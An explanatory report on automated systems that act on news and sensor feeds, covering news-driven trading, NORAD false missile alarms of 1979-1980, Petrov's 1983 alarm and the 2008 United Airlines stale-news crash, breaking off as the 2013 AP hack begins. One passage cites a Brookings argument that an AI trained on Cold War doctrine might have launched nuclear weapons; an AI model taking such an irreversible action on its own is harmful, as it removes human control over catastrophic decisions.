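# How autonomous systems that act on news and data feeds behave and fail in practice

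## What these systems are and how a feed becomes an action

Some computer systems read a continuing stream of outside information, called a feed, and act on it, often faster than a person could read it. A feed may carry news articles, social media posts, market prices or sensor readings. A trading program may sell a company's shares within a second of a bad news report. An earthquake network may send warnings to phones before anyone has looked at the seismograph. Well-known failures go back at least to the missile warning computers of 1979, and the most recent involve language models that hold money and trade with it.

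Three conditions define these systems. The input has to be a stream that the system does not control, which excludes a payroll program that reads records written by the company running it. A rule or a model has to decide what happens next, which excludes a screen of headlines that an analyst watches. The result also has to reach something outside the system, so software that only files articles in an archive is excluded. For example, an exchange may receive an order, the public may receive a warning, or a borrower may lose collateral.

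A system can influence a feed without controlling it. A program that sells shares pushes their price down. If that program or another one reads the new price and sells more shares, the first sale has helped cause the second, forming a feedback loop.

### From an article to an order

The steps from feed to action are easiest to see in news trading, because vendors advertise what they sell to trading firms and researchers have measured some of the results. Suppose that at 10:15 a.m. an invented company, Harlow Pumps, announces that its profit will fall well short of its forecast. A newswire carries the story and quotes an analyst at a bank. A fund that owns Harlow shares runs a program that sells a company's shares when news about the company is new and clearly bad.

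The program has to collect the article. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) distributes Reuters news to financial firms. Its sales brochure, *Human generated. Machine readable*, describes a headlines-only feed for the fastest trading and a slower one with the full text. A fund on the headline feed learns that Harlow has cut its forecast but not why. The connection can drop or lag. The item can also be false, so its provenance matters, meaning where it came from and whether anyone can check. A trusted name does not guarantee that a report is true. In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's real Twitter account. The LSEG feeds mix Reuters reporting with more than 140 other sources, some of which supply AI-generated briefs.

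Next the program needs a date and a company. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026), a preprint, started with 3.13 million US news items from 2010 to early 2026 and kept the 63.4% that concerned a single company, because a story about several leaves it unclear which share to trade. A second filter compared each remaining article with others about the same company from the previous five trading days and removed close matches, which made up 43.5% of what was left. Much of what a program receives about Harlow Pumps will therefore be repetition. A program that mistakes an old story for a new one is acting on stale data, which is information that was once true but that the system treats as current. Timestamps help only in part, because they record when a publisher sent an item, not when the event took place.

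Next, the software interprets the article. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) reports that RavenPack, which scores Dow Jones articles for trading firms, delivers its scores about 300 milliseconds after an article appears. One score, from 0 to 100, measures how relevant the article is to each company in it. A company at the centre of an identified type of event gets 100, while a bank advising on a takeover gets around 20. Another score measures sentiment, with 50 as neutral. Harlow might get 100 for relevance and 25 for sentiment, while the analyst's bank might get a relevance score too low to trigger trades in its own shares. At this step, the software can attach the story to the wrong company or mistake good news for bad, which are the errors people tend to imagine first.

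The fund's program compares the scores with its trigger, the condition that makes it act. Suppose the rule is to sell when relevance is at least 90, sentiment is below 30 and the story is new. People choose these cut-offs, and their choices vary. RavenPack recommended a relevance cut-off of 90 to the users whom von Beschwitz and colleagues studied, but *Machine Learning Panel Data Regressions with Heavy-tailed Dependent Data* (2020) uses 75 and cites RavenPack's guide for it. Loosening the trigger produces more false alarms, in which the system acts although the event did not happen, but fewer missed alarms, in which the event happens and the system does nothing.

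Harlow's scores meet the rule, so the program sends an order to sell. The trade can still go wrong even if the program has read everything correctly. Other traders may have sold first, leaving only a lower price, or the order may be so large that it pushes the price down itself. Kirtac capped simulated trades at 10% of the value traded in a share that day to keep the results realistic. In live trading, a similar cap also limits the damage from a mistake.

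Finally, the system should record what it received, how it scored the item and what it did, because without that record nobody can reconstruct a failure. Vendors improve their software and then rescore old articles with it, so an archive that holds only the new scores shows numbers that no trader saw at the time.

### Making news readable to programs

Computers traded automatically long before they read the news. *Good news or bad?* (Milne-Tyte, 2007), a radio report, described the older kind of trigger, in which the computer places an order when a share leaves a preset price range. News was harder to use because it came as ordinary prose.

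In the spring of 2007, two vendors took different approaches to making news readable by programs. Dow Jones (2007) announced a feed that put economic and company news into labelled fields, so that a program did not have to interpret sentences. According to Apama (2007), which supplied software to trading firms, the labels showed such things as whether earnings were up or down and whether they beat analysts' estimates. Mondo Visione listed further tags for unexpected news about bankruptcies, stock splits, restated accounts and changes of executives. Reuters (2007) kept the prose and scored it, giving numerical values to words and phrases and combining them into a positive, neutral or negative rating of the company. Adoption seems to have been quick. Knowledgespeak reported an estimate by Aite Group, a research firm, that 35% of quantitative firms used some machine-readable news feed, up from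 2% three years earlier.

Von Beschwitz and colleagues studied what happens when such scores are wrong. RavenPack launched its fast service in 2009, released improved versions in 2011 and 2012, and ran each version over articles going back to 2004. The researchers treated the 2012 version's scores as the best available and looked for articles that the earlier software had scored differently at the time. When the earlier software had wrongly marked an article as highly relevant, the share price at first moved much as it did after a truly relevant one. The move began to reverse after about 30 seconds, long enough for a quick human reader to catch up, and most of it was gone within two minutes.

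These movements were very small. In the first five seconds, the extra effect compared with similar articles from before the launch was about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the share price. The regression estimate of the reversal was about as large but not statistically significant. A 2018 revision, *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa), describes small distortions that the market corrects quickly.

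The same comparison shows how often the earlier software missed relevant articles. The sample contains 321,912 article-company pairs from between the launch and September 2012 that the 2012 software rated highly relevant. The earlier software had failed to flag 7,342 of them, or 2.3%. Prices responded more slowly to the missed articles. On average, 13% of the two-minute price movement came in the first five seconds, but for these articles the share was 1.3 percentage points lower. This gap did not exist before 2009, when no trader could have received the scores, which is good evidence that the scores caused it. The true error rate must be higher than 2.3%, because the method counts only mistakes that RavenPack later corrected.

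A more basic weakness of word scores is that they can misread a sentence like "Losses were smaller than feared", which is good news but contains two bad words. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) notes that fixed vocabularies struggle with negation, context and specialist phrasing, and this is the main reason trading researchers have turned to language models, which process the whole passage. These models can also extract events and relations between companies, compute figures from financial documents and condense long reports, according to *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of the field.

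How much better they are at trading is less certain. Kirtac tested whether an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, and a standard financial word list could predict from 190,236 articles whether a share would beat the market over the following three days. Llama 3 was right 78.7% of the time and the word list 50.3%, which is about chance. A success rate near 79% would be extraordinary for share prices, and the same model was right only 61.2% of the time on public news and prices. The published figures are also inconsistent. Overall accuracy has to lie between the success rates on winning and losing shares, yet Kirtac reports 51.1% and 52.4% for the word list on those two groups and 50.3% overall. The timings are easier to believe. Llama 3 took 112 milliseconds per article and the word list took 2.3, a real disadvantage for a firm that uses Llama 3 and wants to be first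 to trade on a headline.

Vendors now sell news as both scores and text. LSEG still attaches sentiment, relevance and novelty scores to stories about more than 47,000 companies (*News Services*), and it also offers language models a direct connection to the articles (*News*). More than 60 financial institutions have connected to LSEG's data through language models, according to Markets Media's *LSEG More Valuable in an AI World*. Some of the text is also produced with AI. Reuters uses generative AI to help produce earnings summaries, and a journalist reviews each one, according to Information Today's *LSEG partners with Reuters to launch AI-driven news format*.

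### Scheduled figures and free text

A program that trades on the monthly US jobs number has a much easier task than one that reads articles about Harlow Pumps. The release time, the field that will hold the figure and economists' forecast are all known in advance, so the program only has to subtract the forecast from the figure. WatersTechnology's *StreamBase Relaunches NewsScope App* describes a sample program of this type, which generated orders from a consumer sentiment indicator in the Reuters feed. Gandel wrote in *Tweet Retreat* (*Fortune*, 2013) that most news-driven programs still responded only to particular events like the jobs number.

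Such programs can receive a wrong figure, or receive the right one later than their competitors. The delay can have a commercial rather than a technical cause. In 2013, New York's attorney general rebuked Thomson Reuters for selling some fast traders economic survey data two seconds before other customers got it (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015, *First to 'read' the news*). But a false bankruptcy report cannot fool a program that waits only for the jobs number. A program that reads free text has to work out whether anything has happened, to whom, and when, and anyone who can get text into the feed can try to influence the answer. Company press releases fall between these two kinds of input. The 2018 revision of the RavenPack study found that scores moved the market most when the article was a press release, which is timelier and easier for an algorithm to interpret.

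### Alerting, recommending and acting

Instead of selling, the fund's program could have alerted a trader or prepared an order for the trader to confirm. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a widely used model of automation, divide a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these four functions to a different extent. A missile warning system, for example, automates the first two almost completely and leaves the choice of response to people.

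For the last two functions, engineers often use a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised. PetroWiki, an engineering reference site, reproduces a revised form of it. At the lowest level, a person does the whole task except for the operation itself, which the machine carries out. At higher levels, the computer first suggests options, then acts if a person approves, and at the top it does everything alone. A person who must approve an action before the system takes it is called a human in the loop. The scale also has a level at which the computer acts unless a person objects. The difference matters most when the person is busy or asleep, because the computer will then go ahead, whereas a system that requires approval will do nothing.

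Most systems alert people, recommend an action or act themselves, but these categories overlap. *News-based trading strategies* (2018) defines news trading as detecting announcements in order to trigger transactions, then adds that many regard it as a tool to support human decisions. Thomson Reuters (2015) suggested that its customers could have a program trade less, or quote more cautious prices, when it detects worrying news, until a person can look into it.

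Alerting is the lowest of the three degrees, but it is not always the safest. When software sends an alert straight to the public, no one checks it for mistakes before people see and believe it. If a false earthquake warning goes to a million phones, people will have reacted before an expert can withdraw it. How severe a failure is depends on who receives the output and how long they have to check it, as well as on whether the software places the order itself.

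### What the record leaves out

Most knowledge of these systems comes from incidents, which are a biased sample. A program that wipes billions off a market for five minutes attracts journalists and investigators, while the thousands of articles that programs read correctly that day go unreported. Incident reports can show how a system fails, sometimes in great detail, but they cannot give a failure rate because they leave out the number of successes. The RavenPack study is valuable partly because it started from all the articles rather than from incidents.

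The bias hides some failures as well as making the systems look worse than they are. Price errors that vanish within two minutes rarely reach the news, and a missed alarm may leave no trace, since a trade that a program failed to make looks the same as one it never considered.

Trading firms guard their code, which adds to the difficulty. Von Beschwitz and colleagues had to rely on confidential conversations with RavenPack's managers to learn how widely large investors used the service. The researchers inferred what programs did from prices and volumes, and could not measure the effect of firms that process news with their own software. Regulators have more access, but not always enough. *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, an article in The DESK about a US Securities and Exchange Commission review of algorithmic trading, notes two market disruptions for which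 no one found a clear source. It adds that the exchange operator CME could see most trading in US government bonds and their futures, but no regulator could.

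## False alarms in missile warning systems, 1979 to 1983

Some of the best-documented early failures come from the computers that monitored satellite and radar feeds for a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States. A false alarm could send bomber crews running to their aircraft. After a series of such alarms, two US senators investigated. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the system worked and counts its everyday alarms, which most incident reports leave out.

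### From sensor to command post

Satellites gave the first sign of a launch by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars then tracked the missile. The two methods depend on different physics, so the same thing is unlikely to cause errors in both. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less.

Most radar data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, whose computers were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate site. The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar that looked for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four command posts. SAC could therefore compare the direct sensor data with the output of NORAD's computers.

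The computers filled the displays, but only people could order a response. When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect US forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater found that none had ever taken place. They gave these figures for the other two:

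| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |

The routine conferences dealt with real physical events, such as heat sources that resembled a rocket, or with changes to the sensors. They occurred because the alarm threshold was low enough to catch every launch. A falling rocket body in October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980 led to two of the four threat assessment conferences. NORAD's own equipment caused the other two. NORAD spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of this before June 1980.

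*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, U.S. missile warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. A later posting by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives the number of missiles as 1,400. The data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and it had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion and says NORAD's commander later admitted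 that the exact failure could not be replicated.

Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulated data had the signatures of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers could not have dismissed the data from the pattern alone.

Officers had to check the sensors to tell whether the attack was real. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described this check in a report to President Carter, which Odom, a White House aide, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, partly because they had direct lines from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and showed none of the more than 200 incoming submarine missiles on NORAD's display. By Brown's account, officers judged the attack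 false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown was much closer to the events, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

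NORAD then banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. It also built a separate test facility, which GAO says cost $16 million. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds.

Test data entered the live system twice more before the new facility opened. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer processed a simulated target as a real one on 5 March 1980, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position the next day. No forces reacted either time. Before the second test, the organisers gave all users 72 hours' notice and opened a shared voice line, so the officers who saw the false data knew where it might have come from.

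### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a message that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts to check that its lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in a communications device failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it never showed the error, and the staff there had no way to see what they were sending to the other command posts.

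The fault had appeared on 28 May, but for only six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC called NORAD, which saw no missiles. SAC still ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines, less than two minutes after the first false display. Its display later showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 and then 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

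Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different posts had different numbers on their screens.

The response continued anyway. According to a fact sheet that the national security adviser sent to Brown (Brzezinski, 1980), the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before an officer at the Pentagon stopped it. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also required Pacific Command to prepare its own airborne command post for take-off. That plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended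 its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

NORAD installed software to catch the error if it recurred and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false numbers appeared again. The new software failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes, after which NORAD switched to a backup computer. Engineers blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests.

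The longer-term repairs went beyond the chip. NORAD removed the missile counts from its line-check message, added error checks and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. SAC's duty officer, who had been instructed to alert the crews at any indication of attack, now usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, describes a stricter rule, under which SAC would not act until NORAD had expressed confidence in its system or direct sensor data had arrived. GAO later reported that false events were still occurring and that computers at different command posts did not process data identically.

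### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided to report the warning to his commanders as a false alarm. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds had triggered it.

Petrov later said his main reason was the number of missiles. According to Physics Today, he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage, and he also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

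His main reason, an assumption about American strategy, was weaker than the checks available to the American officers. A small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership would have proved it wrong. The radar was better evidence, but it could have detected missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first.

The evidence about the incident is also thinner. Much of it comes from Petrov's recollections, whereas memos about the American alarms were written within days. Accounts of the aftermath mostly describe how Petrov's superiors praised him, questioned him repeatedly and then reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. They contain much less about what engineers did to the satellite system.

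### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that a strike aimed at them could leave nobody able to order retaliation, so during the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive, the conditions it is said to check include whether nuclear bombs are exploding and whether contact with political and military leaders has been lost. If the conditions were met, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

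According to the Archive, Perimeter's strike was semi-automatic and officers still had to launch the command rockets, despite the system's reputation as a fully automatic doomsday machine like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. The Archive also suggests that Perimeter may have kept human safeguards to a minimum. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, was uneasy about so much automation with launch orders in the hands of so few people. His concern is compatible with the officers' role in the launch, because with their superiors out of reach, the officers in the bunker would have had to rely largely on the same indications that had activated the system.

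Perimeter's current status is unclear. The Archive says that it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that its later history will remain obscure unless Russia declassifies documents.

### Would a rule have done as well?

American officials found their own false alarms reassuring because, as Hart and Goldwater wrote, the electronics had produced false information but people had evaluated it correctly. However, the most important check was simple enough to write as a rule: a warning counts as an attack only if satellites and radars both report it over lines that bypass NORAD's computers. This rule would have rejected the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

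In June the stricter rule would have done better than SAC did. The person who ordered the engines started was following an instruction to act on any sign of attack, so the human in the loop was in effect applying a badly chosen trigger. Hart and Goldwater defended the order as prudent because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape and starting their engines did not commit them to an attack. Still, the new procedure SAC adopted after June was closer to the stricter rule.

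The rule would also have rejected Petrov's alarm, but only after waiting for the radar. Waiting is dangerous if submarine missiles are already close, because they could destroy sensors and command posts. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recounts in his memoirs that Brzezinski was a minute away from waking Carter when he heard by phone that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates links the 3 a.m. call to the training data of November 1979, but the time would also fit the alarm of 3 June 1980.

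A rule must also treat a silent sensor carefully, because the sensor may be broken. In November 1979 officers knew that the satellites and radars were working. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 was harder to judge in another way, because the missiles were real. Confirming the launch would not have shown whether it was an attack, so officers needed to know where the missiles would land. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that they had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A program could also calculate where missiles would land, but only if someone had included that step.

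People are most useful when a problem is unforeseen, but Hart and Goldwater were unsure how far to trust them in such cases. They noticed confusion in the command posts even after officers had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began during such a malfunction. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

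Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on Cold War doctrine might have launched nuclear weapons in crises such as that of September 1983. That would depend on its instructions, since a program required to wait for radar confirmation would not have launched. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) suggests that it may not matter much whether AI processes the data, and focuses on how people, organisations and information interact. The flight of Pacific Command's plane supports this view. Nobody misread the data at that point, but a conference meant to calm people down was also a signal to prepare for take-off.

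The officers were also lucky with the timing. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the false alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors would have detected real launches, making the cross-check much less clear.

Soviet warning systems also monitored the United States. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, creating a feedback loop. A US defence official could not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Checking a second sensor would not have helped the Soviet officers, because the American bombers really would have been starting their engines.

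## False news in the stock market: 2008, 2013 and 2025

NORAD's officers could check a warning against satellites and radars that did not share its fault. A trader who sees a report that an airline has gone bankrupt rarely has such independent evidence. Other news services may have copied the report, and the share price may be falling only because other traders believe it.

False reports moved US share prices within minutes in 2008, 2013 and 2025, and each time press reports blamed trading programs. In the 2008 case, which concerned United Airlines, server records show almost to the second how software made an old article look new. In all three cases, it is much harder to establish who or what traded on the false report.

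### How an old article about United became news

United's parent company, UAL, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2002. A *Chicago Tribune* article about the filing remained in an online database that the paper shared with Tribune Company's other newspapers, including the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. Nearly six years later, software and people together spread the article to Wall Street.

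Cohen's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008) gives Google's records of what happened on the Sunday morning, and Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008) gives the newspaper's records. The times for Monday come from Carvalho, Klagge and Moench's *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2009), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and from CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). All times are Eastern.

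| Time | Event | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 7 September, 1:00:34 a.m. | Someone opens the 2002 article on the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website | Unclear |
| 1:17:35 a.m. | Google's crawler copies the website's business page, which has no link to the article | Machine |
| By 1:36:03 a.m. | The website adds the article to its list of most-viewed business stories, and a reader clicks on it | Machine, then person |
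| 1:36:57 a.m. | The crawler follows the link, and Google News lists the article as new | Machine |
| 1:39:57 a.m. | The first reader arrives from Google News | Person |
| Monday 8 September, 10:53 a.m. | A reporter at an investment newsletter posts a summary to Bloomberg terminals | Person |
| 10:57 a.m. | United's shares, which stood at $11.85 a few minutes earlier, start to fall sharply | Unclear |
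| 11:00 a.m. | The price reaches $3.00 | Unclear |
| 11:06 a.m. | Bloomberg News reports United's denial | Person |
| 11:07 a.m. | Nasdaq halts trading, with the price back at about $8 | Unclear |

Tribune believed that the single visit at 1:00 a.m. put the article on the list, because almost nobody was reading the business pages at that hour. The copy of the page that Google saved 17 minutes later does not contain the link, so either the list updated slowly or a later visit was responsible, but in both cases a story needed very few readers to be listed as "popular".

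The article was undated, and the only date on its page was the current one, which the *Sun-Sentinel* printed under its logo, according to Talking Biz News' *Tribune, Google now agree on how United Airlines story appeared*. Google's crawler found a link that had not been there 19 minutes earlier, leading to a page with that day's date, so the software classified the article as new.

Google News did not show the article on its headline pages. Ovide and Vascellaro (2008) reported in *UAL Story Blame Is Placed on Computer* that people could find it by searching and that Google emailed it to those who had set up alerts about United. For about the next 33 hours, the article had no visible effect on the market, which was closed for most of that time.

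On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a small Florida firm that follows companies in financial trouble, searched Google for "bankruptcy" and "2008". The United story was the top result. Richard Lehmann, the firm's president, told the Los Angeles Times (*Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, 2008) that the reporter trusted the story because of its date and because the page also had an item about Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news. The story dated United's filing to "Monday morning", which happened to match the day of the search.

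The article also gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at about $12, and readers' comments beneath it dated from 2002. The reporter posted a summary anyway. According to Freed (2008), in *Site posts old story on bankrupt United*, Bloomberg did not edit items from outside firms, but all its users could see the headline. Lehmann defended the summary as accurate, except that "it was five years ago."

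The report gained credibility each time a person or program passed it on, although nobody added evidence. The *Sun-Sentinel*'s list measured attention, but Google's software treated a place on the list as a sign that the story was new. The reporter relied on Google's date. Traders then saw the headline on a terminal that cost about $20,000 a year and that they used all day for real news. Bloomberg labelled the item as coming from an outside firm, but a Bloomberg spokeswoman told CJR that many people missed this.

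Lehmann checked the story only after his phones started ringing. He quickly saw that no other service on Bloomberg had it and asked Bloomberg to remove it. Bloomberg did so at 11:08, after Nasdaq had already stopped trading, according to McClatchy Newspapers' *How an online time warp blindsided United Airlines* (2008).

### Tribune's account and Google's

Tribune first suggested that Google had highlighted the old story over the weekend, and that the resulting traffic put it on the most-viewed list. Server records ruled this out, and Tribune confirmed that the first reader from Google arrived after the link had appeared.

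Tribune then argued, more convincingly, that the article's web address had never changed and that Google's crawler had visited it on 2 and 3 September, apparently treating it as old. When the crawler reached the same address through a new link, Tribune said, Google's software treated the article as breaking news. Tribune added that it had asked Google months earlier to stop using this crawler to collect its newspapers' stories for Google News. *Google, UAL Gaffe Underscores Need for Smarter Web Crawlers* (Boulton, 2008) reports that a Google spokesperson denied Tribune had made that request.

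Google replied that the *Sun-Sentinel* had listed an undated article among its popular stories and put a fresh date above it. The two accounts are compatible. A date in the article would have prevented the mistake, and so would software that kept a long enough record of the addresses it had already seen. The filter that Kirtac used to remove repeated news looks back only five trading days, so it would have accepted a six-year-old article as new.

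Danny Sullivan, a writer on search engines, told Boulton that 90% of the blame lay with people who put a major story on a financial wire without basic checks. Some investors suspected that someone had manipulated the website's traffic to frighten shareholders, but Tribune reported no sign of fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission opened a preliminary inquiry, according to *Probe into how Google mix-up caused $1 billion run on United* (Harvey, 2008).

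### Did programs sell United first?

Within days, several publications reported as fact that trading programs had read the headline and sold. HotHardware's *Internet Bots* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* attributing the first sales to programs that trade on headlines and earnings data. Boulton went further and wrote that programs searching the web for news had made the trades, and that human traders were not the cause. He cited no trading records and named no firms to support this.

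The timing is evidence against Boulton's version. The article had been in Google News since early Sunday, so a program using that feed could have sold as soon as the market opened at 9:30 on Monday. United's shares barely moved for the next 83 minutes and collapsed only after the summary reached Bloomberg.

A program reading Bloomberg headlines is harder to rule out. According to the Fed study, the sharp fall began about four minutes after the post, which is very slow for software but reasonable for people who see a headline, talk to a colleague and place an order. But the sources disagree about when the post appeared. Freed gives 10:43 and McClatchy Newspapers gives 10:55. McClatchy also reports that the shares were still at $11.51 at 10:56, so even if the latest of these times is right, the price changed little for about a minute after the post.

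Emanuel Derman, a specialist in financial models, doubted at the time that firms would let a machine sell on a story that nobody had looked at. In *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, he suggests that impatient people started the selling and that programs following the price then joined in. He also recalls that investors had long confused the telecoms company MCI with an unrelated company on Nasdaq, moving the wrong share price on MCI's news, a mistake people could make without an algorithm.

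Lehmann also blamed computers, but he thought the falling price had set off automatic sell orders. These orders use the older kind of trigger, a preset price, and involve no reading of news. This would help explain how the price fell from nearly $12 to $3 in three minutes.

A study by Lei and Li, which Carvalho and colleagues summarise, found that traders made heavy use of orders that go to several exchanges at once and take the prices on offer there. Trades became more frequent but not larger. This shows that people or programs were trading in a great hurry, but not which of them read the news. Most likely, people reacted to the headline and automatic orders deepened the fall, but the published evidence does not prove it.

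### A week below the expected price

United's shares resumed trading at 12:30 p.m. near $11.25, after the company's denial and Bloomberg's correction. They closed at $10.92, 11.2% below Friday's close. Nasdaq refused to cancel the earlier trades, so investors who had sold at $3 had to accept their losses.

Some of the 11.2% might have had nothing to do with the false report, because the whole market moves and airline shares also respond to the price of oil. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated what United's shares would have done without it. Their model is:

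r(United) − r(f) = c + β₁[r(market) − r(f)] + β₂[r(airlines) − r(f)] + β₃[r(oil) − r(f)] + e

Each r is a return, meaning the percentage change in price over a period (15 minutes in the main version). The risk-free interest rate is r(f). The market is the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and the other two factors are crude oil and a world index of airline shares. The three β values measure how strongly United's shares usually moved with each factor. The constant is c, and e is the part of United's return that the factors do not explain.

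The researchers estimated these values from prices between 3 March and 5 September 2008. The three factors explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. They then started from Friday's closing price, entered the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil after the false report, and set e to zero. Adding up the predicted returns gave the path that United's price would probably have followed. The error bands around this path widen with the square root of the number of periods, because small errors accumulate.

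The actual price stayed below the lower two-standard-error band until the end of Wednesday 10 September. It fell as low as $9.12 on Thursday and did not return to the predicted path until the following Tuesday. From Tuesday to Friday of the first week, the price differed from the prediction by an average of 19%. Over the nine days from 16 September, the average gap was 0.3%, which suggests that the model worked well and that the earlier gap was real.

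American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell, although the article did not concern them. Their shares were down between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest and closed down between 2.5% and 5.3%. At the lowest prices, these four airlines and United had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value. Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, put the loss at $4.2 billion, including United's suppliers, and found that other companies rebounded sooner than United. Carvalho and colleagues found that the effect lasted about as long in the four airlines as in United, and attribute the difference to the other study's use of broad industry indices.

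The slow recovery is hard to explain, because everyone could know by Monday afternoon that the report was false. Carvalho and colleagues tested three possible reasons:

- Traders might have avoided the shares after the shock, making them harder to sell and so less valuable. But the gap between buying and selling prices was close to normal from Tuesday, and trading was slightly heavier than their model predicted.
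- Investors might have become unsure which news about United to trust and reacted more strongly to bad news. That should have made the price more volatile and sharp falls more common, but on the following days it did not.
- United might have suffered from fears about the banks, a week before Lehman Brothers collapsed. Adding a measure of banks' health to the model hardly changed the result.

A later summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011), leaves the question open. The method attributes every unexplained movement to the false report, so any other bad news that week about United, or about US airlines in particular, would look the same in the model. The size and timing of the initial fall leave no doubt that the false report caused it, but the evidence is weaker for the days that followed.

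Old news can also move prices when it is true. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 2001 study of EntreMed, a biotechnology company whose shares jumped after a front-page *New York Times* article about a discovery that *Nature* had published more than five months earlier. Investors who had missed the discovery learned something about EntreMed from the article, whereas United's shareholders learned only that an old article had reappeared.

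### A false post from a real account

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, had taken over the account, so a program that checked only whether the account was genuine would not have detected the false report.

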